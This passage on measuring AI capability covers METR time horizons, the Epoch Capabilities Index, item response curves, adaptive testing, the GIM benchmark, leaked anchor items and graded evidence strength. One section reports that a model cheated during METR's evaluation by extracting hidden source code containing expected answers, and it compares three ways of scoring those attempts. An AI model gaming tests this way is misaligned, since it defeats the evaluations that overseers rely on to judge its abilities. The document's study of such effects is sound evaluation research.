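Adding more long tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 much more precise. But GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, mostly because the tasks changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The intervals overlap, so the two versions are consistent, but a trend on this scale still depends partly on the choice of tasks. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons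 by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the larger collection "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed humans on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), Mythos was still the last model on the chart in October.

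With so few long tasks, how a few results are counted can determine the estimate. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
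| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about four and a half doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

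### Linking benchmarks through shared models

METR has to find out how long each task takes people, whereas Epoch AI places benchmarks on a common scale using only the models' scores. In theory, if the one-parameter item response curve holds, different sets of items should give the same estimate of a model's ability, apart from sampling error. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this test-free measurement.

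Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar curve to a benchmark's average score:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope of the benchmark's curve. As with a single item, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how widely the items vary in difficulty. If the items are about equally hard, the curve is steep and the benchmark saturates soon after models start to succeed. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a shallow curve can distinguish between models over a wider range.

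Suppose four models have taken an easy test, a hard test or both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 73% | 4.7% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| D | not taken | 88% | 3.5 |

The scale needs a zero and a unit, so the tester sets the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A model's capability is then its log-odds on the easy test, so A, B and C have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2. On the hard test, B's log-odds are −3 and C's are −1. One unit of capability raises the log-odds by 2, so the hard test's slope is 2. C would need another half unit of capability to reach 50%, so the hard test's difficulty is 2.5. Model D has log-odds of 2 on the hard test, which puts its capability one unit above the difficulty, at 3.5.

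The tester can now compare A and D even though they took no test in common. The curve predicts that D would score 97% on the easy test and A less than 1% on the hard one. If C were the only model to have taken both tests, the tester could not separate the hard test's slope from its difficulty. If that slope were 1 instead of 2, the same scores would put D at 5.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties and slopes of 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They fitted all the values at once by minimising the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values. WinoGrande, an old common-sense test that is easy for modern models, set the zero and unit of the scale.

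Models with informative scores on two benchmarks make it possible to link those benchmarks on a common scale. GPT-5 mini, for instance, scored 78% on a practice version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. These scores help place FrontierMath well above the contest in difficulty. Models that score near 0% or 100% on either test contribute much less.

The resulting scale covers a range that no single benchmark could. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, and o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1 2.28, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

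The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale that uses different numbers. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the original study and some of its researchers took part, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and GPT-6 Astra has 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### One number for many abilities

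Like the item response curves, the equation reduces each model's ability to a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than the equation predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Two models with the same index can therefore differ considerably in how well they code or interpret images.

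Ho and colleagues defend using one number because it is the simplest option and predicts most scores well. The equation explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. They suggest adding further dimensions in future work. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering.

Krakauer found signs that a single dimension is becoming less adequate for comparing models. The analysis looked for the weighted combination of four benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. This combination accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among the four released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer notes that four models are too few to confirm a second dimension. Saturation may also have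 contributed to the drop. Recent models score close to the ceiling on three of the benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval, and scores that differ mostly by chance correlate only weakly with other scores.

When models have different strengths, the choice of benchmarks determines how much each strength counts. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, although the questions would be the same. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. When they repeated the analysis with 100 random selections of benchmarks, 95% of the selections gave a yearly improvement between 0.43 and 0.64 units. The overall trend is therefore fairly robust, but a specialised model's position could still change a good deal depending on the benchmarks chosen.

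METR limits its claim to tasks like its own. It has found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence about whether a model can do legal work that takes a person two hours.

### Beyond the hardest items

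A linked scale is least certain at the top, where the newest benchmarks have few high scores. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most models are still on the flat lower part of the curve. In the example of the four models, a small change in the score of B, a weak model, would also shift the estimate for D, the strongest. If B had scored 8% on the hard test instead of 4.7%, the fitted slope would have been 1.4 instead of 2, and D's estimated capability would have been 4.1 instead of 3.5, with no change in D's own score.

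At the other end of the curve, a score of 100% fits any sufficiently high capability. The penalty on large values keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on the penalty as well as the data. Faulty items create a false limit. If 6% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%, which the equation treats as log-odds of 2.75, however high the model's real ability. Ho and colleagues list such errors among the limitations their scale inherits from the benchmarks. Linking a saturated benchmark to other tests can therefore preserve the comparison with older models, but measuring further progress requires harder items that are free of such errors.

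Some researchers instead extend the trend past the hardest items. Ho and colleagues project a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they convert to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). They call the forecast naive and warn that slower growth in computing power, or AI systems that speed up research, could change the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) omits models with horizons above 16 hours, as METR advises, but extends the fitted line to 2,000 hours, a full working year. It describes the resulting dates as extrapolations and says its uncertainty bands do not account for METR's choice of tasks.

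Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for a model to stay the same beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. A 300-hour task might be much harder for a model than a 30-hour one, or only slightly harder if most of the extra time is routine work. A straight line fitted to the shorter tasks can't show which is true.

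### What one unit means

Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI models is already curved within the measured range. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures, but most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

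The method also estimates each model's ability without converting it to minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from the improved curve did. METR's chart may therefore show relative ability well even where its values in minutes are inaccurate.

The units of the ECI have no such outside meaning. Switching from WinoGrande's scale to the present one changed GPT-5's score from 2.65 to 150, just as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Such a switch preserves the relative sizes of the differences between models, but those sizes depend on the assumed curve. On the logistic curve, a rise from 90% to 99% represents 6.6 times as much progress as a rise from 50% to 59%. The two rises are equal on a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which Ho and colleagues found fitted the data about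 as well. Stanford AIMS Lab also lists the freedom to choose the curve as a caveat to this kind of measurement.

Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means, and suggest two ways to interpret the numbers. One is to compare them with the scores of familiar models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, and o1-mini is about halfway between them. But people's impressions may not match the scale. In a version of the analysis with older data, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was almost twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress less noticeable, or that sparse data on early models distorted the fit.

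The other way is to convert capability to METR's time horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own estimates. Capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Some of this correlation is expected, because newer models tend to score higher on any measure. The conversion is also affected by the uneven relationship between minutes and difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found.

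Ho and colleagues argue that, for many purposes, the unit needs no intuitive meaning. Ranking models requires only their order, which a different curve would mostly preserve. Claims about the speed of progress depend more on the spacing between models' scores. Ho and colleagues found that yearly improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024. However, their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none, and they recommend treating such a signal as a reason to look for other evidence.

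## Dividing a limited number of items between range and precision

A benchmark's budget pays for a limited number of items, so each item the designer places at the top of the ability scale leaves one fewer for the middle, where most models may be.

### 400 items placed in two ways

Suppose a designer is limited to 400 items that all follow the one-parameter item response curve. A concentrated test puts all 400 at difficulty 0, while a spread test puts 80 at each difficulty from 0 to 4 in steps of 1. The total item information determines the standard error of a model's estimated ability, so the designer can compare the two tests before anyone writes an item.

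For a model of ability 0, each item in the concentrated test has an information of 0.25, so the total is 100 and the standard error is 1/√100, or 0.10. In the spread test, the information per item falls as difficulty rises, from 0.25 to 0.197, 0.105, 0.045 and 0.018. These values sum to 0.614, so with 80 items at each difficulty the total is 49 and the standard error is 0.14. For a model of ability 4, each item in the concentrated test has an information of only 0.018, so the total is 7 and the standard error is 0.38. In the spread test, the same five values apply in reverse order, so the standard error is again 0.14.

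| Model's ability | Standard error, concentrated test | Standard error, spread test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.27 |

The spread test is less precise than the concentrated test for abilities below about 1.3 and more precise above that. Two models with abilities of 0 and 0.5 are 3.5 standard errors apart on the concentrated test and 2.6 on the spread test, so either test would usually detect the difference. But two models with abilities of 4 and 4.5 are only 0.8 standard errors apart on the concentrated test, compared with 2.3 on the spread test. A designer using only items of difficulty 0 would need about 2,800 of them to match the spread test's precision at ability 4.

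The concentrated test is still better if all the models of interest have abilities near 0, but the designer of a frontier benchmark rarely knows in advance whether they do. The hardest items may contribute almost nothing until stronger models appear.

### Adaptive testing

The spread test is inefficient partly because it gives every item to every model. For a model of ability 4, the 160 items at difficulties 0 and 1 supply only a tenth of the information, and leaving them out raises the standard error from 0.14 to 0.15. Adaptive testing, a method from educational exams, chooses the items for each test-taker during the test. It requires a bank of items whose response curves the tester has already estimated from other models' answers.

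1. The tester starts with a provisional estimate of the model's ability, such as the average of earlier models.
2. The software calculates how informative each unused item would be at that ability and gives the model the most informative one.
3. It then estimates the ability again from all the answers so far.
4. It repeats the selection and the estimate until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

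For example, the tester might start by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model solves it, the estimate rises to 0.40, so the next item has a difficulty of 0.40. A second success raises the estimate to 0.74, and a failure on a third item, of difficulty 0.74, lowers it to 0.45. After these three items, the standard error is still 0.76. Reducing it to 0.2 would take about 96 well-matched items in total.

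In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested this procedure on models during training. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks, including MMLU and the common-sense test HellaSwag. They then tested six other open models at 61 to 94 stages of training each. Models generally improve during training, so scores on a useful test should keep rising. Hofmann and colleagues therefore measured saturation by the rank correlation between training stage and score, which is 1 if the score rises at every stage.

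| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Random items, scored by estimated ability | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive items, scored by estimated ability | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Choosing items adaptively produced most of the improvement with 50 items, while scoring by ability, which accounts for each item's difficulty, produced most of it with 500. In one case, the accuracy of the model OLMo2-7B on 500 random HellaSwag items levelled off during the last 30% of training, while its ability as estimated from adaptively chosen items kept rising.

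On MMLU, adaptive testing gave results that fluctuated less between training stages than random selection did, and it better predicted the models' ranking on a related benchmark, using a fiftieth as many items. On average across the benchmarks, however, models' ranks from ten adaptive items differed from their ranks on the related test by 10.1 places, compared with 9.1 for 500 random items. The number of items needed also varied within a single training run. When Hofmann and colleagues ended each HellaSwag test once it reached a fixed precision, the test took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway.

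Adaptive selection also avoided most items with wrong answer keys, because strong models fail these items about as often as weak ones, which gives the items low estimated discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

If the tester needs only a ranking, the test can stop even sooner. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a method that stops once it has separated the models with a chosen level of confidence. With 2% of the full evaluation budget, the method produced rankings that had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the true ones, 0.13 higher than rankings from random items. But separating similar models may take almost the whole benchmark, as Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation.

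Adaptive testing can delay saturation, but it can only choose from the items in the bank. In the eleven benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed, nearly all the items were more than 2 units too easy for the best models. On the one-parameter curve, such an item gives at most 42% as much information as a well-matched one, so even the best selection would need more than twice as many items for the same precision. Hofmann and colleagues tested mostly small models, for which the existing benchmarks still had plenty of hard items.

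### GIM and its 53 test configurations

The Grounded Integration Measure (GIM) is a benchmark from Meta with 820 new problems, 615 of them public. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tried to make the problems hard without requiring specialist knowledge. In one, a historian has a letter dated 1955 that mentions a meeting, and asks where and when the meeting took place. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States introduced in 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery and the meeting may never have happened.

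For 528 of the problems, experts divided the ideal answer into criteria, typically six. Language models score each criterion, so an answer can earn partial credit. This eases the trade-off between range and precision somewhat, because a problem with both easy and hard criteria can distinguish between models over a wider range of ability than a single right-or-wrong question can.

Patel and colleagues calibrated the items on 53 test configurations. All but one were models at a particular reasoning setting, and the other was a pilot group of people using AI tools. Each model usually attempted each problem five times, and five judges scored the answers. The fitted equation was

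log-odds of the score = a(ability − difficulty) + judge's leniency + random error

where a is the item's discrimination. The judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, and the leniency term corrects for this. The fit treats missing answers as missing rather than wrong. GPT 5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had a lower average score than at the next setting down, because 2.3% of its attempts failed for technical reasons, but its estimated ability was higher.

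The results cover 47 of the configurations, from 22 models, and their abilities span about 3 units. Reasoning settings mattered about as much as the choice of model. Raising the setting from low to high added 0.92 units for Claude 4.6 Opus and 0.62 for GPT 5.4. Raising it from high to the top setting added only 0.012 for GPT 5.4 Pro, well within the error. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 0.17 with medium reasoning and −0.85 with none.

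Estimated abilities correlated at about 0.99 with plain average scores, so the calibration hardly changed the overall ranking. It mainly helps when runs are incomplete or use different judges.

GIM can still measure improvement beyond the strongest model, which earned full marks on about 39% of the problems. Patel and colleagues also point out that many items have difficulties well above that model's ability of 1.63, with the middle 90% of items ranging from −3.3 to 10.3. These difficulties are weaker evidence, because the equation can assign a very high difficulty to an item that models partly solve. It does this by extending a shallow curve far beyond the abilities of the models tested. For example, a model of ability 0 still scores about 12% on an item with a discrimination of 0.2 and a difficulty of 10.

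The stated precision is also doubtful near the ceiling. Most of the 95% intervals are about ±0.05, from the formula

standard error = σ/√(sum of a² over the items)

where σ is the typical size of the random error. The formula does not depend on how far the model's ability is from the item's difficulty, so a problem that the model always solves counts as much as one it half solves. But a perfect score enters the calculation as 99.9% however able the model is, and can't reflect any further improvement. The real uncertainty for the strongest models is therefore probably larger than ±0.05.

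### The cost of hard items

Each GIM problem took about 11 person-hours to write and check, and the whole benchmark took roughly 9,000. At that rate, adding 80 items at a new top level would take about 880 person-hours. The same number of items would probably take longer for a test such as FrontierMath, whose problems only specialists can write and check.

Hard items also take more work to write as models improve. GIM designed each problem so that at least two of three frontier models would fail it, and revised or discarded those that all three solved easily. If the share of drafts that are hard enough falls from half to a tenth, writers need five times as many drafts for each accepted item.

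Adaptive testing reduces the computation needed to run a test, which can be considerable. A full GIM run takes about 56 million tokens per configuration, plus the judging. But adaptive testing does not reduce the work of writing the items, and may increase it, because the bank needs many items at every level of difficulty. To measure a model of ability 4 with a standard error of 0.10, an adaptive test would need 400 items near that difficulty, and the spread test has only 80 there.

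With few items at the top level, each faulty item also distorts ability estimates more. Suppose 8 of the 80 hardest items in the spread test have wrong answer keys that no model matches. The estimate for a model of ability 4 falls by only about 0.08, because many other items are still informative. The estimate for a model of ability 6 falls by about 0.4, because the model would otherwise fail only about 16 of the 400 items and the wrong keys add another 7 failures.

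### Dependence on earlier models, and checks by outsiders

If none of the models used for calibration solved an item, their answers show only that it is very hard. Hofmann and colleagues explain that all such items effectively receive the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these items, but the calibration doesn't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly.

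The number of calibration models matters too. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark. Few benchmarks have results from so many models, and hardly any of those models can be at the frontier. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) notes that developers more often have tens of thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of models, which makes curves fitted to right-or-wrong answers unstable. It proposes also using which wrong option a model chose.

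GIM's partial credit also provides more information per answer. Patel and colleagues checked whether 53 configurations were enough to calibrate the items. They removed each of the 47 reported configurations in turn, recalibrated the items and re-estimated the removed configuration's ability. No estimate moved by more than 0.063 units. However, when they removed a model at one reasoning setting, the same model often remained at other settings. A new model that was stronger than all the rest and came from another developer would be a harder test. Ling and colleagues warn that methods based on earlier models' answers may lose their advantage over random sampling after a large gain in performance.

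Outsiders can check an accuracy score by counting correct answers, but an adaptive score is harder to verify because two models may have answered different items, and the same model may get different items on a second run. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete log of each test. An outsider also needs the item parameters and the estimation method. GIM's developers released the scoring software and the parameters for the public problems, but an outsider can't recalculate the part of a score that comes from the 205 private problems.

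Item-level records also help with maintenance. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) shows that they reveal MMLU questions on which models with higher overall scores tend to do worse than models with lower ones, which suggests that the questions may be faulty. Maintainers can then repair or replace those questions and keep the rest.

### Frozen, refreshed and anchored tests

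Models eventually outgrow a test's items, however well the designer places them. The maintainers can then leave the test as it is, replace all the items, or replace most of them and keep the rest as anchors. Anchor items appear in both editions, so they can be used to compare scores between the two.

| Design | Comparisons over time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen set | Any two models tested with the same harness, whatever the date | Strong models reach the ceiling, and items leak into training data |
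| Refreshed set | Only models tested on the same edition | Old models must take the new edition, which is impossible if their developers have withdrawn them |
| Refreshed set with anchors | Models tested on different editions, with some added error | The anchors must keep the same difficulty |

Scores on two editions are not directly comparable, but anchors can put them on one scale. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the usual method, which holds the anchors' parameters constant from one edition to the next.

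Suppose 100 anchor items had a difficulty of 1 in the old edition. An old model with an ability of 1 solves half of them. A new model solves 88%, so its log-odds are 2 and its ability is 3. If the new model solves half of the new items, their difficulty must also be 3. The tester can then work out, without running the old model, that it would solve about 12% of the new items.

The anchors have to be informative for both generations of models. After several editions, no single set is informative for both the oldest and the newest models, so the maintainers have to link each edition to the one before, and the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 0.2.

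Editions can also be linked through models tested on both, as with separate benchmarks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the time horizons of seven models on the old and new versions of METR's task collection. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so the new version apparently stretched the scale. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 31 shared models, if they vary as much as those seven, and that the smallest change seven models can reliably detect is about 25%. Costa recommends choosing the shared models or items in advance so that they cover the previous range of scores.

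### Leaked anchors

Anchors stay in use longer than other items, so they have more time to leak into training data. Suppose the new model has memorised 20 of the 100 anchors. It would have solved most of these anyway, so its score rises only from 88% to about 90.5%. But near the ceiling, that small rise moves its estimated ability from 3 to 3.25. If it has memorised half of the anchors, the estimate rises to about 3.8.

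The error then affects the scores of models that have memorised nothing. If the tester believes the new model's ability is 3.25 and it solves half of the new items, the tester sets their difficulty at 3.25 instead of 3. Every later model scored on those items receives an extra quarter of a unit, which can be mistaken for progress but comes from the leak.

Leaks seem to do less harm to comparisons between models of the same period. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and reworded items from four benchmarks. A model that has memorised an item should do better on the original wording. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect contamination. Models deliberately trained on test items scored an average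 of 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the reworded one, after correction for differences in difficulty. On GSM8K, one such model fell 17 places on the reworded items.

This is reassuring about rankings but not about anchors, because Xiao and Cheng compare models with each other and so can't detect a leak that helps all of them equally. In a comparison over time, such a leak raises the scores of every new model and none of the old ones. They also tested older open models, and they warn that the method may miss contamination in reasoning models.

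Testers can look for anchors that have become unusually easy compared with the others, and remove them before linking the editions. This works if only a few have leaked, but if all have leaked to a similar extent, none stands out. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses whole benchmarks as anchors for a price index of AI services, shows how hard this check can be. For seven of its ten anchors, it had no models from before the benchmark's release to compare with later ones. When it grouped models by calendar year instead, six of the nine anchors it could test behaved differently over time. Leaks could explain this, but developers may also have improved some skills faster than others.

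Keeping the anchors private lowers the risk but does not remove it, because testing a model usually requires sending the items to its developer's servers. The GIM team relies on agreements that forbid training on this data. It also plans to flag any model whose abilities on the public and private problems differ by more than two standard errors. When the team finds that models have memorised a public problem, it intends to remove that problem, recalibrate the rest and rescore the published models.

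Costa also proposes testing the same panel of open models repeatedly. Their weights do not change, so an old copy cannot have memorised items that leaked after its training. In the example, the old model of ability 1 would solve 11.9% of the new items if their difficulty is 3, and 9.5% if it is 3.25. The tester would need about 700 new items to tell these rates apart, or fewer if several old models were tested.

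## What it means to grade the strength of evidence

When models reach the ceiling of a test, the designer can add harder items or keep the same questions and weaken the evidence for the answers. Suppose every model says that a man stole a watch when the item describes a clear video of the theft. The designer can replace the video with a blurred one, and then with a witness who saw someone of about the same height. Models that agree about the clear video may respond differently to the weaker evidence. To put these items on a scale, the designer needs to measure how strongly each piece of evidence supports an answer.

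### The likelihood ratio and its logarithm

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of a loaded die that shows a six in a third of throws. A fair die shows a six in a sixth of throws, so a six has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the loaded die. A throw that isn't a six has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8, which slightly favours the fair die.

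The ratio determines how far the evidence should move a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the two dice are equally likely at the start, a six changes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in favor of the die more likely to roll a six, a probability of 67%. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of this ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights of independent clues add up like weights on a pair of scales. Alan Turing, who used the method to break German naval codes in the Second World War, measured weight in decibans:

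weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A six weighs about 3 decibans and any other number about −1, so two sixes and three other numbers weigh about as much as a single six. Good considers one deciban roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation, also recommends using logarithms to grasp how strong evidence is.

| Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Probability, starting from even odds |
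|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 20 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 99.9% |

No finite weight of evidence gives a probability of exactly 100%, but in practice evidence is conclusive when the remaining doubt is too small to affect any decision.

### Strength, difficulty, length and stakes

The strength of evidence is separate from the difficulty of reasoning about it. A correct proof settles a mathematical question even if few people can follow it. An unreliable forecaster's prediction of rain is weak evidence, though anyone can understand it. In most benchmarks, the answer follows conclusively from the item, and only the reasoning varies in difficulty. For example, a designer who hides a decisive clause in a long contract makes the item harder without weakening the evidence.

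The strength of evidence and the difficulty of an item can still change together. Combining five weak clues takes more reasoning than reading a confession, so a model may fail because it can't combine the clues. Control items that state the likelihood ratios and ask only for the resulting probability can help detect this.

More text does not necessarily mean more evidence. Good (2003) points out in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* that using the same evidence a second time adds no weight. If ten newspapers reprint one witness's account, a reader who knows they are reprints has only one witness's evidence, despite having ten times as much text.

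Good also argues that the weight of evidence should depend on probabilities and not on what is at stake. A blurred video supports the accusation just as strongly whether the watch was worth ten dollars or ten thousand, though the watch's value may change how the police should respond.

Vivid wording has no weight of its own either. If a witness would be just as likely to mention "a scarlet coat flapping in the rain" whether or not the accused was there, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1. Details can be evidence when honest witnesses tend to give more than liars. A designer can avoid this complication by describing evidence in the same style at every level of strength.

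The strength of a fact as evidence depends on what else the reader knows. Good discusses an argument by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz that courts should not admit evidence that a husband had beaten his wife, because few such husbands go on to murder their wives. But in a murder trial, the court already knows that someone has killed the wife. Given that, and using Dershowitz's own statistics, Good puts the odds of the husband's guilt at about 10 to 1 if he had beaten her about once a year, before considering any other evidence. A test designer who left out the fact that the wife was killed would label the beatings as weak evidence when they are strong evidence.

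### Moving dots and the psychometric function

Perception researchers have long used tests with graded evidence. In *Can Monkeys Choose Optimally When Faced with Noisy Stimuli and Unequal Rewards?* (2009), Feng, Holmes and colleagues showed two monkeys a cloud of white dots for half a second. Some dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest flashed at random places. The monkey then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. The task was easy when at least half the dots moved together and became harder as that share fell. When no dots moved together, there was no right answer, and the researchers gave rewards at random. The question and the form of the answer were the same at every level.

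Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, adapted this design to AI models. A model that runs without randomness gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so repeating a trial adds no information. They therefore made many images at each strength and varied irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the shapes. The designer of a written test could vary names, dates and the order of clues in the same way.

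The psychometric function describes how success depends on the strength of the evidence, x. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual formula, here with g for the guess rate and l for the lapse rate:

P = g + (1 − g − l) × F(x)

The psychometric function has the same form as the four-parameter item response curve, with an upper limit of 1 − l, where l is the lapse rate, the error rate that remains however strong the evidence is. But an item response curve shows how accuracy on one item varies with the ability of the model, while a psychometric function shows how one model's accuracy varies with the strength of the evidence. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold is the strength at which F reaches one half, and the slope is how steeply F rises there. With two possible answers, the guess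 rate is 50%.

Researchers often define the threshold as the strength at which the subject reaches a chosen success rate. *Functional correlates of optic flow motion processing in Parkinson’s disease*, a study of people watching moving dots, used 80% correct, while other studies use 75%. Thresholds are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

Different parameters require items from different parts of the range. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a system to choose the most informative next stimulus. The system chose stimuli near the threshold to estimate the threshold and slope, and extreme, easy stimuli to estimate the guess and lapse rates, since errors on easy stimuli are more likely to be lapses than failures of perception. A graded test therefore needs some conclusive items, even if every model solves nearly all of them.

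### Models that tie on conclusive evidence

Two subjects can do equally well with conclusive evidence and still have very different thresholds. In *Processing of motion boundary orientation in macaque V2*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2021) trained two monkeys to judge which way a line was tilted. The line was visible only as the boundary between dots moving in opposite directions. When all the dots moved coherently, both monkeys were right at least 95% of the time. The threshold for being right 75% of the time was 36.7% of dots moving coherently for one monkey and 67.2% for the other. The monkeys may not have been exactly tied at full coherence, since the paper reports only that both reached 95%, but a test with only the clearest displays would have shown little of the difference between them.

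The same can happen with two AI models. Suppose model A has a threshold of 10 and model B a threshold of 30, on a scale where 100 is conclusive evidence. Both have a guess rate of 50%, a lapse rate of 2%, and F(x) = 1/(1 + (threshold/x)⁴).

| Strength of evidence | Model A correct | Model B correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.8% | 50.0% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 74.0% | 50.6% | 23.4 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 57.9% | 37.3 |
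| 40 | 97.8% | 86.5% | 11.3 |
| 100 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 0.4 |

With conclusive evidence, each model would have to answer more than 10,000 items for the gap between their scores to reach 1.96 standard errors. At a strength of 20, about ten items each would be enough. The models also score similarly at a strength of 5, because both are mostly guessing, so very weak evidence produces a floor effect.

If the test stopped at a strength of 40, B would miss 13.5% of the strongest items, and a tester might mistake that figure for B's lapse rate. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts only errors that persist where the curve has levelled off. Assuming that a model never lapses is the opposite mistake, because a few careless errors on conclusive items would then make the fitted curve rise too slowly and distort the estimates of threshold and slope.

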